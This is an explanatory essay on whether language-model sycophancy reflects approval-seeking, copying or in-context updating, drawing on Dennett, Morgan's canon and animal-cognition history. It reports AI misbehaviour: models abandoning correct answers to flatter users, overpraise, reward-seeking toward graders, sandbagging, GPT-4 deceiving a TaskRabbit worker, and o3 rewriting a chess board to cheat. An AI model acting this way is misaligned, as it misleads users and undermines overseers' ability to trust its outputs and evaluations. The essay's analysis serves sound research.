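# When it is justified to say that a language model seeks approval, and when it is only copying

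## Background: sycophancy and the explanations on offer

In research on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or good judgment warrant. For example, a user asks a model a multiple-choice science question, and the model correctly picks helium. The user then asks the same question but adds "I believe the answer is hydrogen", without giving any argument or evidence, and the model picks hydrogen.

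In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) use this case to illustrate a switch they studied in three fairly small open models. In their version, the user names hydrogen by its letter in the list of options. The exchange looks the same whether the model was trying to please the user, as many people would say, repeated a word it had just read, or took the user's opinion as a reason to think hydrogen was right.

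### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. In the helium case, the outcome depends almost entirely on the step that produces the token naming the answer. Helium has the highest probability there without the user's opinion, and hydrogen does with it. The opinion only has to shift the odds by more than helium's lead, and need not erase anything the model learned about helium. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this point, because a model that starts with a large lead can keep its answer while giving the user's words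 just as much weight as a model that switches.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers set by training. Most of this training happens in pretraining, which adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts what comes next in books, articles, code and forum conversations. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue it plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining produces a base model. Nobody has yet rated its answers, so if a base model already agrees with the user that the answer is hydrogen, a reward for pleasing people cannot be the reason.

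Developers then turn the base model into an assistant, usually by first training it on example dialogues. Many go on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training adjusts the assistant's parameters so that it produces answers the second model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, this training will strengthen agreement. The assistant need not have any notion of being rated, because the score changes its parameters from outside, and a model can reliably produce high-scoring answers without representing the score.

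The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which successive layers update. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how the word "hydrogen" in the user's sentence can affect the answer several lines later. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads that copy by completing repeated patterns. Suppose the text contains A followed by B, and A later appears again. A head in an early layer has already recorded at B's position that A came just before it. At the second A, a head in a later layer finds that position and raises the probability that B comes next. This works even on sequences of random tokens, so the text doesn't have to mean anything or come from a speaker. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains how attention heads learn to do this during training.

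### The forms of sycophancy

Researchers use the one word for at least four behaviours.

The helium switch is an example of factual sycophancy, in which a model gives a false answer that the user has endorsed to a question it would otherwise get right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and counts the model's answer of 5 as sycophantic agreement only if the model answers 6 to a neutral version of the question. Without this check, a wrong answer given out of ignorance would be counted as deference.

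A user can also object without proposing another answer. For example, the model answers helium, the user replies "Are you sure?", and the model backs down. In earlier studies reviewed by Yao and colleagues, chat models dropped a correct answer on 10 to 80% of items after such pushback, depending on the model and the wording. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavior stance instability and excludes cases where the user has supplied better evidence, since changing the answer is then right.

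Overpraising is a separate behavior, because a model can reject someone's conclusion and still call the reasoning brilliant. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) score it as the praise in a reply minus the praise warranted by the quality of the contribution and the person's ability, counting any shortfall as zero. For example, "Great job" suits a five-year-old who gets a sum right but would be odd for an engineer who did the same. By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained excessive praise. Sonnet 4.6's rate varied widely by subject, with 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry questions.

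Finally, a model may validate a person's conduct, for example by telling someone who describes a quarrel with a partner that they were in the right. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, call the wider pattern social sycophancy and define it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the image people want to have of themselves. Quarrels have no answer key, so judging what is excessive requires some other standard, such as what other people say about the same situation. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. An automatic classifier made these judgments using criteria that included holding a position under challenge and keeping praise in proportion, so the percentages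 combine several of these forms of sycophancy.

As the range of behaviours called sycophancy has grown, so has the number of definitions. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts them by whether the behaviour concerns the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Forty-four of the papers cover open agreement with a checkable error, as in the helium case. Twelve cover explicit praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and one covers implicit deference to the user's competence. There is therefore likely to be much more evidence about motive for factual sycophancy than for flattery.

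The definitions also differ in their baseline. Some compare the model's answer with the truth, while others compare the size of its shift with the shift an ideally rational agent would make on the same evidence. Suppose the user who says "hydrogen" is a professor of chemistry. The first approach counts any move to hydrogen as a failure, while the second counts only movement beyond what the professor's opinion justifies. Li and colleagues require a cue from the user, a shift toward it, and a resulting loss of what they call epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding and willingness to correct. Under their definition, a reply can be sycophantic without containing a false statement.

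These choices change results. Ye and colleagues note that one benchmark, built on factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. They also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. The experts disagreed widely when they rated 24 specific behaviours. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Most (88.7%) agreed that RLHF or similar preference training is the main cause, but one can hold that view about where the behaviour comes from without believing that the trained model seeks approval.

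### Where the language of approval came from

The idea that models might seek approval predates most measurements of sycophancy. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The applicants include saints, who want to help, schemers, who have their own plans, and sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Cotra wrote that sycophant models "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval". One example is a financial adviser model that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the apparent returns earn it high ratings. Cotra was hypothesizing about the goals that training might give to very powerful future systems, and noted that optimists found the whole analogy too anthropomorphic.

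The following year, Ethan Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy with behavioural tests that they used language models to write. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they found that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer. Later writers disagree about what this work showed about the cause. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) credits Perez and colleagues with introducing sycophancy as a bias that results from RLHF. Yao and colleagues report that the large pretrained models in that work already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. On that reading, the study only weakly supports the idea that training for approval creates sycophancy.

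Most definitions of sycophancy no longer include a motive, but researchers still use words that imply one. Ye and colleagues observe that recent research has largely set aside assumptions about motive, yet they describe that research as treating sycophancy as an "approval-seeking" pattern of behaviour. They assume no intent themselves, because experiments can rarely observe it. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that "complacent" is more accurate than "sycophantic", because a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage and language models have no interests or social goals. Its warning about loaded words is fair, but changing the word does not settle whether a model has anything like a social goal, which is the point in dispute.

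### Rival explanations of the helium case

At least six explanations are on offer for the switch to hydrogen.

- Token copying. The model repeats a token because it appeared earlier in the prompt, whatever it means and whoever said it. The set-up that Chen and colleagues used gives this idea an opening, since the model's reply begins with the same words as the user's sentence, "I believe the answer is", and an induction head would supply the same ending.
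- Excessive in-context updating. In-context updating is changing an answer because of information in the prompt, from any source, and it is usually a good thing. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it more weight than a bare assertion deserves. If so, a false claim credited to a textbook should move the model too.
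- A trained habit of agreeing. Training rewarded agreement often enough that a user's opinion now sets it off, much as people say "fine, thanks" without considering how they are. Human approval shaped the habit, but the model need not represent approval when it answers.
- Playing an agreeable character. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training settles on one of them, the Assistant. If the Assistant is a deferential sort of character, "hydrogen" is what it would say. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) offers some support: across 13 open models, agreeable and disagreeable personas produced different amounts of sycophancy, with a large gap in Qwen 2.5 7B and a much smaller one in GPT-OSS 20B. Assigned personas can matter, then, at least in some models. Whether the default Assistant defers for the same reason is a further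 question.
- Seeking the user's approval. The model represents "hydrogen" as the answer likely to please this user, and gives it for that reason. Were the user's approval no longer at stake, the model should go back to helium.
- Seeking a grader's approval. A grader is whatever scores the model's output: a reward model during training, the scoring program of a test, or a monitor after release. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The user's wishes matter here only if the grader cares about them. A reward-seeking model that expected a fact-checking grader would answer helium, and one that expected a grader with a taste for agreeable replies would answer hydrogen.

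Several of these explanations can be true at once. RLHF might have taught a model to overweight what users say, and a few attention heads might do the overweighting. The model would then have both a trained habit and excessive updating. The character that the model plays might itself want approval, which raises the question of whether the wanting belongs to the character or to the model. Of the six explanations, only the two approval-seeking ones require that a representation of somebody's approval help produce the answer.

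Different forms of sycophancy may also need different explanations. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" cannot be copying a suggested answer, because the question doesn't contain one. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to a claim in the prompt but mostly keep their answer under a bare objection. Every assistant-trained version they could test gave way to such objections more often than its base model. Chen and colleagues found that one set of attention heads carries the user's stated opinion and a different set responds to "Are you sure?". Praise also seems separate, since experimenters can increase or decrease it inside a model independently of agreement.

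Replies alone are a poor basis for telling modes of sycophancy apart. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text of the replies identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the three modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onward. The perfect separation shows that the model processes the three groups of situations differently, but not yet that any of the differences is a motive.

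## What it means to say that a model wants something

Whether a model seeks approval depends partly on what wanting is. Some philosophers say that a system wants something if treating it as wanting that thing predicts its behaviour better than a simpler description does. Others also require an internal state that represents the thing wanted and helps produce the behaviour. A model could meet the first standard but not the second, so two people could agree about every reply it will give and still disagree about whether it wants approval.

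### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the best-known predictive account in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of a chess-playing computer whose opponent is trying to guess its next move.

The opponent could take the physical stance and predict the computer's move by tracing the effects of each electrical signal through the machine. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many physical variables to trace. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that an unplugged machine will do nothing. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the wiring and works through the program's instructions, assuming that the machine runs as its designers intended. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

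That leaves the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the computer wants to checkmate, knows where the pieces are and will choose sensibly, and so predicts that it will make the best move available. The prediction can fail, because the program may have weaknesses or several moves may be equally good. But it still rules out most legal moves, since perhaps half a dozen in a typical position are worth considering.

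In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer is useful, and that it makes no difference whether we call them desires or "goal-specifications". Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. This seems to count too many things as believers. For example, we could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. Dennett answered that everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit, so the ascription yields no new prediction.

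Robert Nozick worried that wants might be only a shortcut for observers who cannot do the calculations, since Martians with a complete physics could predict human beings particle by particle. Dennett replied that these Martians would still miss a real pattern. Suppose they predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would miss that countless other movements, even by a different person, would have had the same effect on the market. On this account, a want groups together actions that differ physically but serve the same end.

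### When the description pays for itself

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used information theory to make the idea more precise. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some such description is shorter than the full list, even if no one has found that description. With enough stray dots, the list of exceptions makes the description as long as the full list.

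Dennett also describes a chess computer made of cells in the Game of Life, a grid in which every cell switches on or off according to one simple rule. Anyone who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly, but finding the next chess move that way would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realises that the pattern is playing chess can look for White's best move instead. Describing the computer as wanting to win is therefore still useful even to someone who knows its mechanism completely. This matters for language models because their developers can read every parameter.

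In the helium case, the claim that the model wants the user's approval adds nothing to the simpler claim that it repeats the answer the user named. Both predict that the model will say hydrogen, but the simpler claim doesn't require working out what the user would like. The claim about approval becomes useful only across cases where repeating the user's answer and pleasing the user require different responses, such as when a user says "hydrogen" but plainly hopes to be corrected.

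Suppose a researcher records whether a model agreed with the user in each of 1,000 conversations. Listing every result takes 1,000 bits. If the repeating rule is wrong 10% of the time, an efficient list of its failures takes about 469 bits. If the approval description is wrong 5% of the time, its failures take about 286. The approval description is then better only if it takes fewer than 183 more bits to state than the rule, including whatever it assumes about what each user would like. A researcher who fills in those assumptions one conversation at a time, after seeing the reply, uses 1,000 bits, as many as the full list.

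The evidence so far gives mixed support for explaining a model's behavior by a single want. Agreeing, backing down and overpraising could all be ways of pleasing people, which would be a short description of all three. However, Gemini's ranking reverses between a factual benchmark and ELEPHANT, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraises far more often on moral reasoning than on chemistry, though chemistry students presumably like praise too. A single want could still explain these results if we add assumptions about what each model expects people to enjoy, but each assumption makes the description longer.

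Saying that a model "wants" something also creates expectations about what else it will do. The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that this stance is the best available tool for explaining what language models do, since knowing about graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone to prompt one. A commenter replied that people use many intentional stances. Nobody who says that a thermostat wants the room warm expects it to make long-term plans. By the same reasoning, someone who says that a model wants approval needs separate evidence to predict that it will hold a grudge against a rude user, or that it will work for several weeks to win that user over.

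Dennett's standard doesn't always favor one interpretation. Two interpreters might predict the same person's behavior equally well for years and still disagree about a crucial case, and Dennett held that there may then be no deeper fact about which of them is right. The same could be true of "it wants approval" and "it gives the user's opinion too much weight as evidence", but concluding this would require first looking for cases in which the two descriptions predict different replies. Dennett also thought that observers can refute an interpretation by forcing its defenders into ever stranger stories. The claim that a model wants approval becomes less plausible if the model insults a user who was seeking praise and a defender of the claim replies that the model must have believed this user enjoys insults.

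### The case for an inner state

As Dennett describes their disagreement, the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern seen in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Behaviour is then the output of a clean inner process plus some noise. Dennett agreed that this could happen, and illustrated it with a program that prints perfect black bars and then adds stray dots. But he also produced bars from blurred clusters of dots, by repeatedly picking small groups of neighbouring dots at random and giving each group the colour of its majority. The resulting bars were fairly sharp, although no single step had drawn one.

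Sycophancy could arise in two ways. A model might represent what this user would like to hear and choose its reply accordingly. Or training might have given it hundreds of separate tendencies that happen to please people, without any representation of approval. If the two models were equally predictable, Dennett would say that both want approval, and Fodor would say that at most the first one does. The definition of approval-seeking used for the helium case follows Fodor, because it requires that a representation of somebody's approval help to produce the answer.

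The stricter standard is useful even to someone who only cares about prediction, because it helps predict what a model will do in cases that nobody has tested. The bundle of tendencies should fail in situations that training didn't cover, such as a conversation with a user whose tastes are very unusual. A model that works out what each person would like should cope with that user, and might also find ways of pleasing people that its developers never saw.

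Dennett thought a system's inner workings mattered. He argued that a simple thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold has hardly any content, because the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer reinterpretations fit, and successful prediction puts tight limits on how the system can work inside. He expected some version of Fodor's theory to prove correct for people, but insisted that it was a separate empirical claim, which one could doubt without doubting that people have beliefs.

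As with a thermostat, a model's behaviour limits how specific a want we can attribute to it. If a model shifts towards "hydrogen" whenever the words "I believe" come before it, whether or not anyone would be pleased, then its inner state tracks a phrase, and the behaviour doesn't justify calling that state a representation of approval.

### Do language models meet either standard?

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), split the question into whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or rules. Researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify whether each square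 was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the internal activity to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit it. Testing whether a model seeks approval would take the same two steps. Reading "this user would like to hear hydrogen" from a model's activity shows that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, one would still have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

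Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on whether language models have dispositions to act. Coding agents break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. But these agents get their goals from the user's prompt and usually start each session afresh, and training may leave them with a mix of tendencies that no single goal unifies. Employees also get many of their goals from other people, and the objection about prompts has even less force against approval-seeking than against coding, because the user in the helium case never asked the model to agree.

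The problem Goldstein and Levinstein take most seriously is that a small change in wording can change what a model does. One of their replies is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say different things to different people. Its inconsistency would then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. This is possible, but people like different things, so almost any set of answers is compatible with a wish to please them. Researchers can test the hypothesis only if they decide what would please each user before looking at the model's answers.

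Frankish's *What are large language models doing?* (2024) starts from Dennett's view but ascribes far less to language models. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac had married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wants to visit the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. We can predict all three answers by assuming the model believes Balzac married in Berdychiv, so Frankish accepts that it has this belief.

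Under Dennett's strategy, we assign a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish argues that a language model has no needs that informing or persuading anyone could meet. To make sense of its replies, we need to assign it only one desire, to play what Frankish calls the chat game, in which a player produces text that is cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this account, a model that says "hydrogen" is making a bad move in this game, not trying to please the user.

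Sycophancy is awkward for Frankish's account because the model's errors repeatedly favour whatever the user said. Frankish allows that models often break the rule about truthfulness, but a desire to play a truthful game doesn't predict errors in one direction. The account needs an addition, which might be a desire for approval or only a change to the rules, so that agreeing with one's partner counts as good play. Frankish describes RLHF as training that improves a model's play, but if raters prefer agreement, it also changes which game the model is learning.

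Frankish's argument that a single desire to chat is enough to explain what a model does also depends on models only producing text. He concedes that the same desire might predict people's words equally well, but says that we credit people with more because their words are connected to many other things they do. Systems that edit files and run programs have begun to show similar connections.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models are agents in the sense that moral responsibility requires. Keshet likens a model's output to a thermometer reading, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, whereas a person's thought about a dog means something to the person who has it. The same prompt can produce different replies because software samples from the model's probabilities. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because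 nothing in the system endorses one reply as its own. A model may state in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding.

Keshet replies to Dennett that predictive success shows how people model a system, not that anything is meaningful to the system itself. Dennett would answer that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. For sycophancy, the more useful reply is that Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility. People say that a dog wants praise without supposing that it could justify its commitments. Even if Keshet is right that nobody should blame a language model, a state that tracks the user's approval might still help to select its replies. Keshet also argues that training rewards predicting tokens, not grasping meanings, but the training objective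 alone does not settle what a system came to represent in order to meet it.

Some theories have different requirements for desire. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), almost all the main theories of belief and desire suggest that agents built on language models can have both. On some versions of the theories it surveys, a desire is partly a disposition to have certain conscious experiences. No experiment on sycophancy could show that a model meets that condition.

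### Whose want is it?

"The model wants approval" could be a claim about the network, about the assistant character whose words it produces, or about whatever exists during one conversation.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. Its answers are consistent, but someone who reruns the final turn, in which it reveals the object, may get a different one that fits the same answers. The character in the conversation is supposed to have an object in mind even though the network never selected one. Wanting could work in the same way. A network can use the same parameters to continue a scene with a courtier who flatters the king or a critic who insults him. The courtier wants the king's approval, but it doesn't follow that the network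 wants anyone's approval.

Unlike the courtier, a commercial assistant is a character that developers train the model to play by default. On Marks and colleagues' persona account, a want that belongs to this character could show up in millions of conversations and look just like an aim of the network. The distinction matters little to an ordinary user, but it affects what happens when the character changes. Suppose a developer instructs the model to play a blunt examiner, and a user who badly wants praise submits a weak essay. We would expect the examiner to be blunt if the want belongs to the usual Assistant, but to go easy on this user if the network itself aims at the approval of whoever is reading. In the second case, we would expect the same leniency from any other character the model plays.

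It matters that the instruction comes from the developer, because a model that is blunt at a user's request may have stopped trying to please that user or may be blunt in order to please them. The persona experiments in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found a much larger gap between agreeable and disagreeable personas in some models than in others, which fits the idea that the answer varies by model. A small gap could also mean that the assigned persona barely changed the model's character.

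A want could also belong to a single conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote yesterday. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and argues that a character's mental states are patterns that arise between the user and the model and are recorded in the text of the conversation. On this view, the character could survive a change of model halfway through. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, however, takes any such mind to be inside the model that simulates it.

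One way to check this is to take a long exchange in which a model has become steadily more flattering and have a different model write the next reply. If the reply is just as flattering, the earlier text is causing much of the flattery, but if the flattery drops to the second model's usual level, it came from the first model. Someone who has only seen the original conversation can't tell which is the case, and so will predict poorly what happens when the user starts a new one.

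### What each view requires as evidence

On Dennett's view, the evidence that a model seeks approval is how well that description predicts its replies. The researcher has to specify in advance what each user would approve of, predict replies in new situations, and do better than the simplest rival rule by enough to justify the more complicated description. The researcher doesn't have to look inside the model. Frankish's version is slightly more demanding, because the rival explanation is a desire to play the chat game, including any rule in favour of agreement that training may have added to it.

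If wants are inner states, showing that a model wants approval requires finding a state that varies with what the user would approve of, even when the wording stays the same. Changing only that state should change the reply. Such a state might affect answers to factual questions but have no effect on praise, so a claim that the model wants approval in general needs the same result for more than one kind of sycophancy.

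None of this would satisfy Keshet, who would want evidence that the model takes its replies as its own and can stand by them or disown them. We can reasonably ask for that evidence before blaming a model, but we don't need it to predict whether the model will say "hydrogen".

Each of these results supports a claim only about the character and setting the researcher tested. To justify saying that the network itself wants approval, a researcher would have to get the same result when the network plays characters who don't care what the user thinks.

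## Morgan's canon and the burden of proof

When a user says "hydrogen" and the model then answers "hydrogen," approval-seeking and token copying explain the reply equally well. A common response is that we should assume copying until someone proves otherwise, because that explanation attributes less to the model. Psychologists have argued about such a rule for more than a century, because animal behavior that looks clever or affectionate may be neither.

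### What Morgan proposed

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not attribute an action to "a higher psychical faculty" if one "which stands lower in the psychological scale" could have produced it. He called this a principle, and *Morgan's Canon* (2019) points out that the word "canon" came later.

Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, illustrates the rule with a dog that learns to open a latched gate with its nose. Trial and error would be enough to explain this. The dog pushes at the gate in various ways, one of them happens to open it, and the dog comes to associate that movement with getting out. Morgan's contemporaries, however, tended to credit such a dog with reason, as if it understood how the latch worked.

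Morgan used "higher" and "lower" to mean places on a scale of mental evolution. He thought that higher faculties evolve out of lower ones, so some human faculties may not yet have appeared in a given species. He thought animal minds most likely differ from ours unevenly, so that a dog might be better than us in one faculty, worse in another and entirely without a third. He also thought this pattern would be the hardest to study, because our own minds would be a poor guide to the animal's.

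Morgan considered and rejected the idea that his canon is a version of Ockham's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler explanations, though many later writers have read it that way. The simplest way to explain an animal's behaviour is often to explain it as we would a neighbour's, and he wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden crack in the earth's crust would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than ages of erosion by a river. Similarly, "it wants to please me" is a simple explanation of a language model's behaviour that requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings, but its simplicity doesn't show that it is true.

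Philosophers have generally thought that Morgan's own argument for the canon fails. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree, though they don't set out to defend the canon. On their reading, Morgan assumes that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Given these assumptions, a behaviour that the lower faculty already produces gives us no reason to think the higher one evolved.

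Something similar might hold for training, which strengthens whatever improves a model's score. A model can repeat an answer that the user has named without representing the user's approval, but it might well need such a representation to please users who never reveal what they hope to hear. On this argument, we should look for approval-seeking in the second kind of case.

In the second edition of 1903, Morgan added that the canon doesn't rule out explaining a particular action by a higher process if we already have independent evidence that the animal is capable of that process. This qualification matters for language models because such evidence now exists for them.

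### The horse and the chimpanzee

Two cases explain why psychologists wanted such a rule. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells both as warnings to AI researchers.

In the early 20th century, crowds watched a horse called Clever Hans answer arithmetic questions by stamping a hoof. He was responding to a cue that his trainer gave unwittingly. A questioner who didn't know the answer would have exposed this, because a horse that can add should still get the sum right, while one that follows cues should fail. More correct answers to his trainer would not have exposed it, since both explanations predicted them.

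The explanation that replaced arithmetic was also social, since Hans was very sensitive to what a person was doing. Finding the cue didn't settle why he followed it. He might have wanted food or his trainer's approval, or he might only have been repeating a well-practised routine. Researchers who show that a model's answer depends on the user's opinion have likewise found the cue, but they still need to explain the response to it.

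The ape-language studies lasted longer. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took it as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But she may have been signing about the water and the bird separately. Nobody had counted how often she put signs together in ways that made no sense, so nobody could tell whether this combination meant anything.

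Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and when he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. He also proposed a more mundane explanation that others had not tested: chimpanzees had learned that making many signs for a favourite thing makes it arrive sooner. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs long and consisted of "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you", repeated in no particular order. After Terrace published these findings in 1979, funders withdrew from the field.

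### The same faults in research on AI

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, has repeated several of these mistakes.

Their example of relying on anecdote is the famous story that GPT-4 supposedly hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who retell the story often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Nobody has published the prompts, so we can't tell how much else the researcher suggested.

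Other studies have control conditions too weak to support their conclusions. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The experimenters told models either to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects or, as a control, to answer correctly, and the models gave more wrong answers when told to do so. This shows that models can underperform on request, but it doesn't distinguish a tendency to hide abilities from a tendency to follow instructions.

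Summerfield and colleagues also object that researchers often don't say what they would expect to see if nothing sinister were happening. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though an unexpected move could just be a bad one.

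Sycophancy research has avoided some of these problems. For example, comparing the model's answer with its answer to a neutral version of the question is a proper control, but it was designed to show that the user's opinion changes the answer. To show that the model wants approval, researchers need a different comparison, such as one in which a source that cannot give approval suggests the same false answer. Collecting more transcripts of models praising bad poems would help us estimate how often they do it, but wouldn't help us explain why.

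The critique has limits, some of which it acknowledges. A study that lacked an adequate control may still have reached a true conclusion. The comparison with apes also fails because AI systems are improving quickly, whereas chimpanzees have not changed since 1979. A negative result about one model may therefore be weak evidence about its successor.

Summerfield and colleagues also consider the objection that we should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming would be so dangerous. They reply that reading the evidence differently because the stakes are high encourages groupthink. This seems right when deciding what to believe. But people can reasonably take precautions against something they consider unlikely, so developers should still consider the harm each kind of mistake would do when deciding how to act.

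### Mistakes in the other direction

When we ask whether an animal has some mental state, we can make the mistake of crediting it with a state it lacks or of denying it a state it has. Sober (2000) points out in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* that Morgan's canon makes the first mistake less common. But a rule that encouraged people to see human-like minds everywhere would make the second less common, and nobody thinks that would be enough to justify the rule.

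The second mistake hinders research. The biologist Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees use a dance to tell one another where food is. Throughout that time, he could have accepted a lower explanation, that bees simply follow the scent on returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted the lowest explanation that fitted his early data.

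Some people treat the canon as a reason to accept the lower of two explanations whenever the evidence fits both. In the helium case, they would conclude that the model copied the word "hydrogen", although nothing in the evidence favours copying. Others only withhold belief in the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower one. Fitzpatrick also objects to this use, because scientists can rarely rule out every alternative and because nobody has to defend the lower explanation with the same care.

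He thinks this has already happened in animal psychology. Because researchers treated associative learning as the default, they assumed it could explain a wide range of behaviour and seldom checked whether it did. People discussing language models could easily make the same mistake with copying, because it sounds modest and mechanical. But copying can't explain why models back down when asked "Are you sure?"

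Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with what he calls evidentialism, the principle that we should accept an explanation only if the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether higher or lower. Anyone who says that a model is "just copying" then needs as much evidence as someone who says that it wants approval. If the evidence favours neither explanation, we should accept neither. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* accepts more bias in individual researchers, and argues that the field gains when those who lean towards human-like explanations compete with those who lean against them. Such competition could also help research on sycophancy, provided that both groups agree on which results would count against them.

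In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner identifies a bias that the canon does nothing to prevent, which he calls anthropofabulation. We tend to define a mental capacity by an exaggerated picture of how humans use it, and then find that animals fall short. One of his examples is the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know. Sceptics led by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli require chimpanzees to reason abstractly about mental states across very different situations, yet Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on such reasoning in most everyday interactions.

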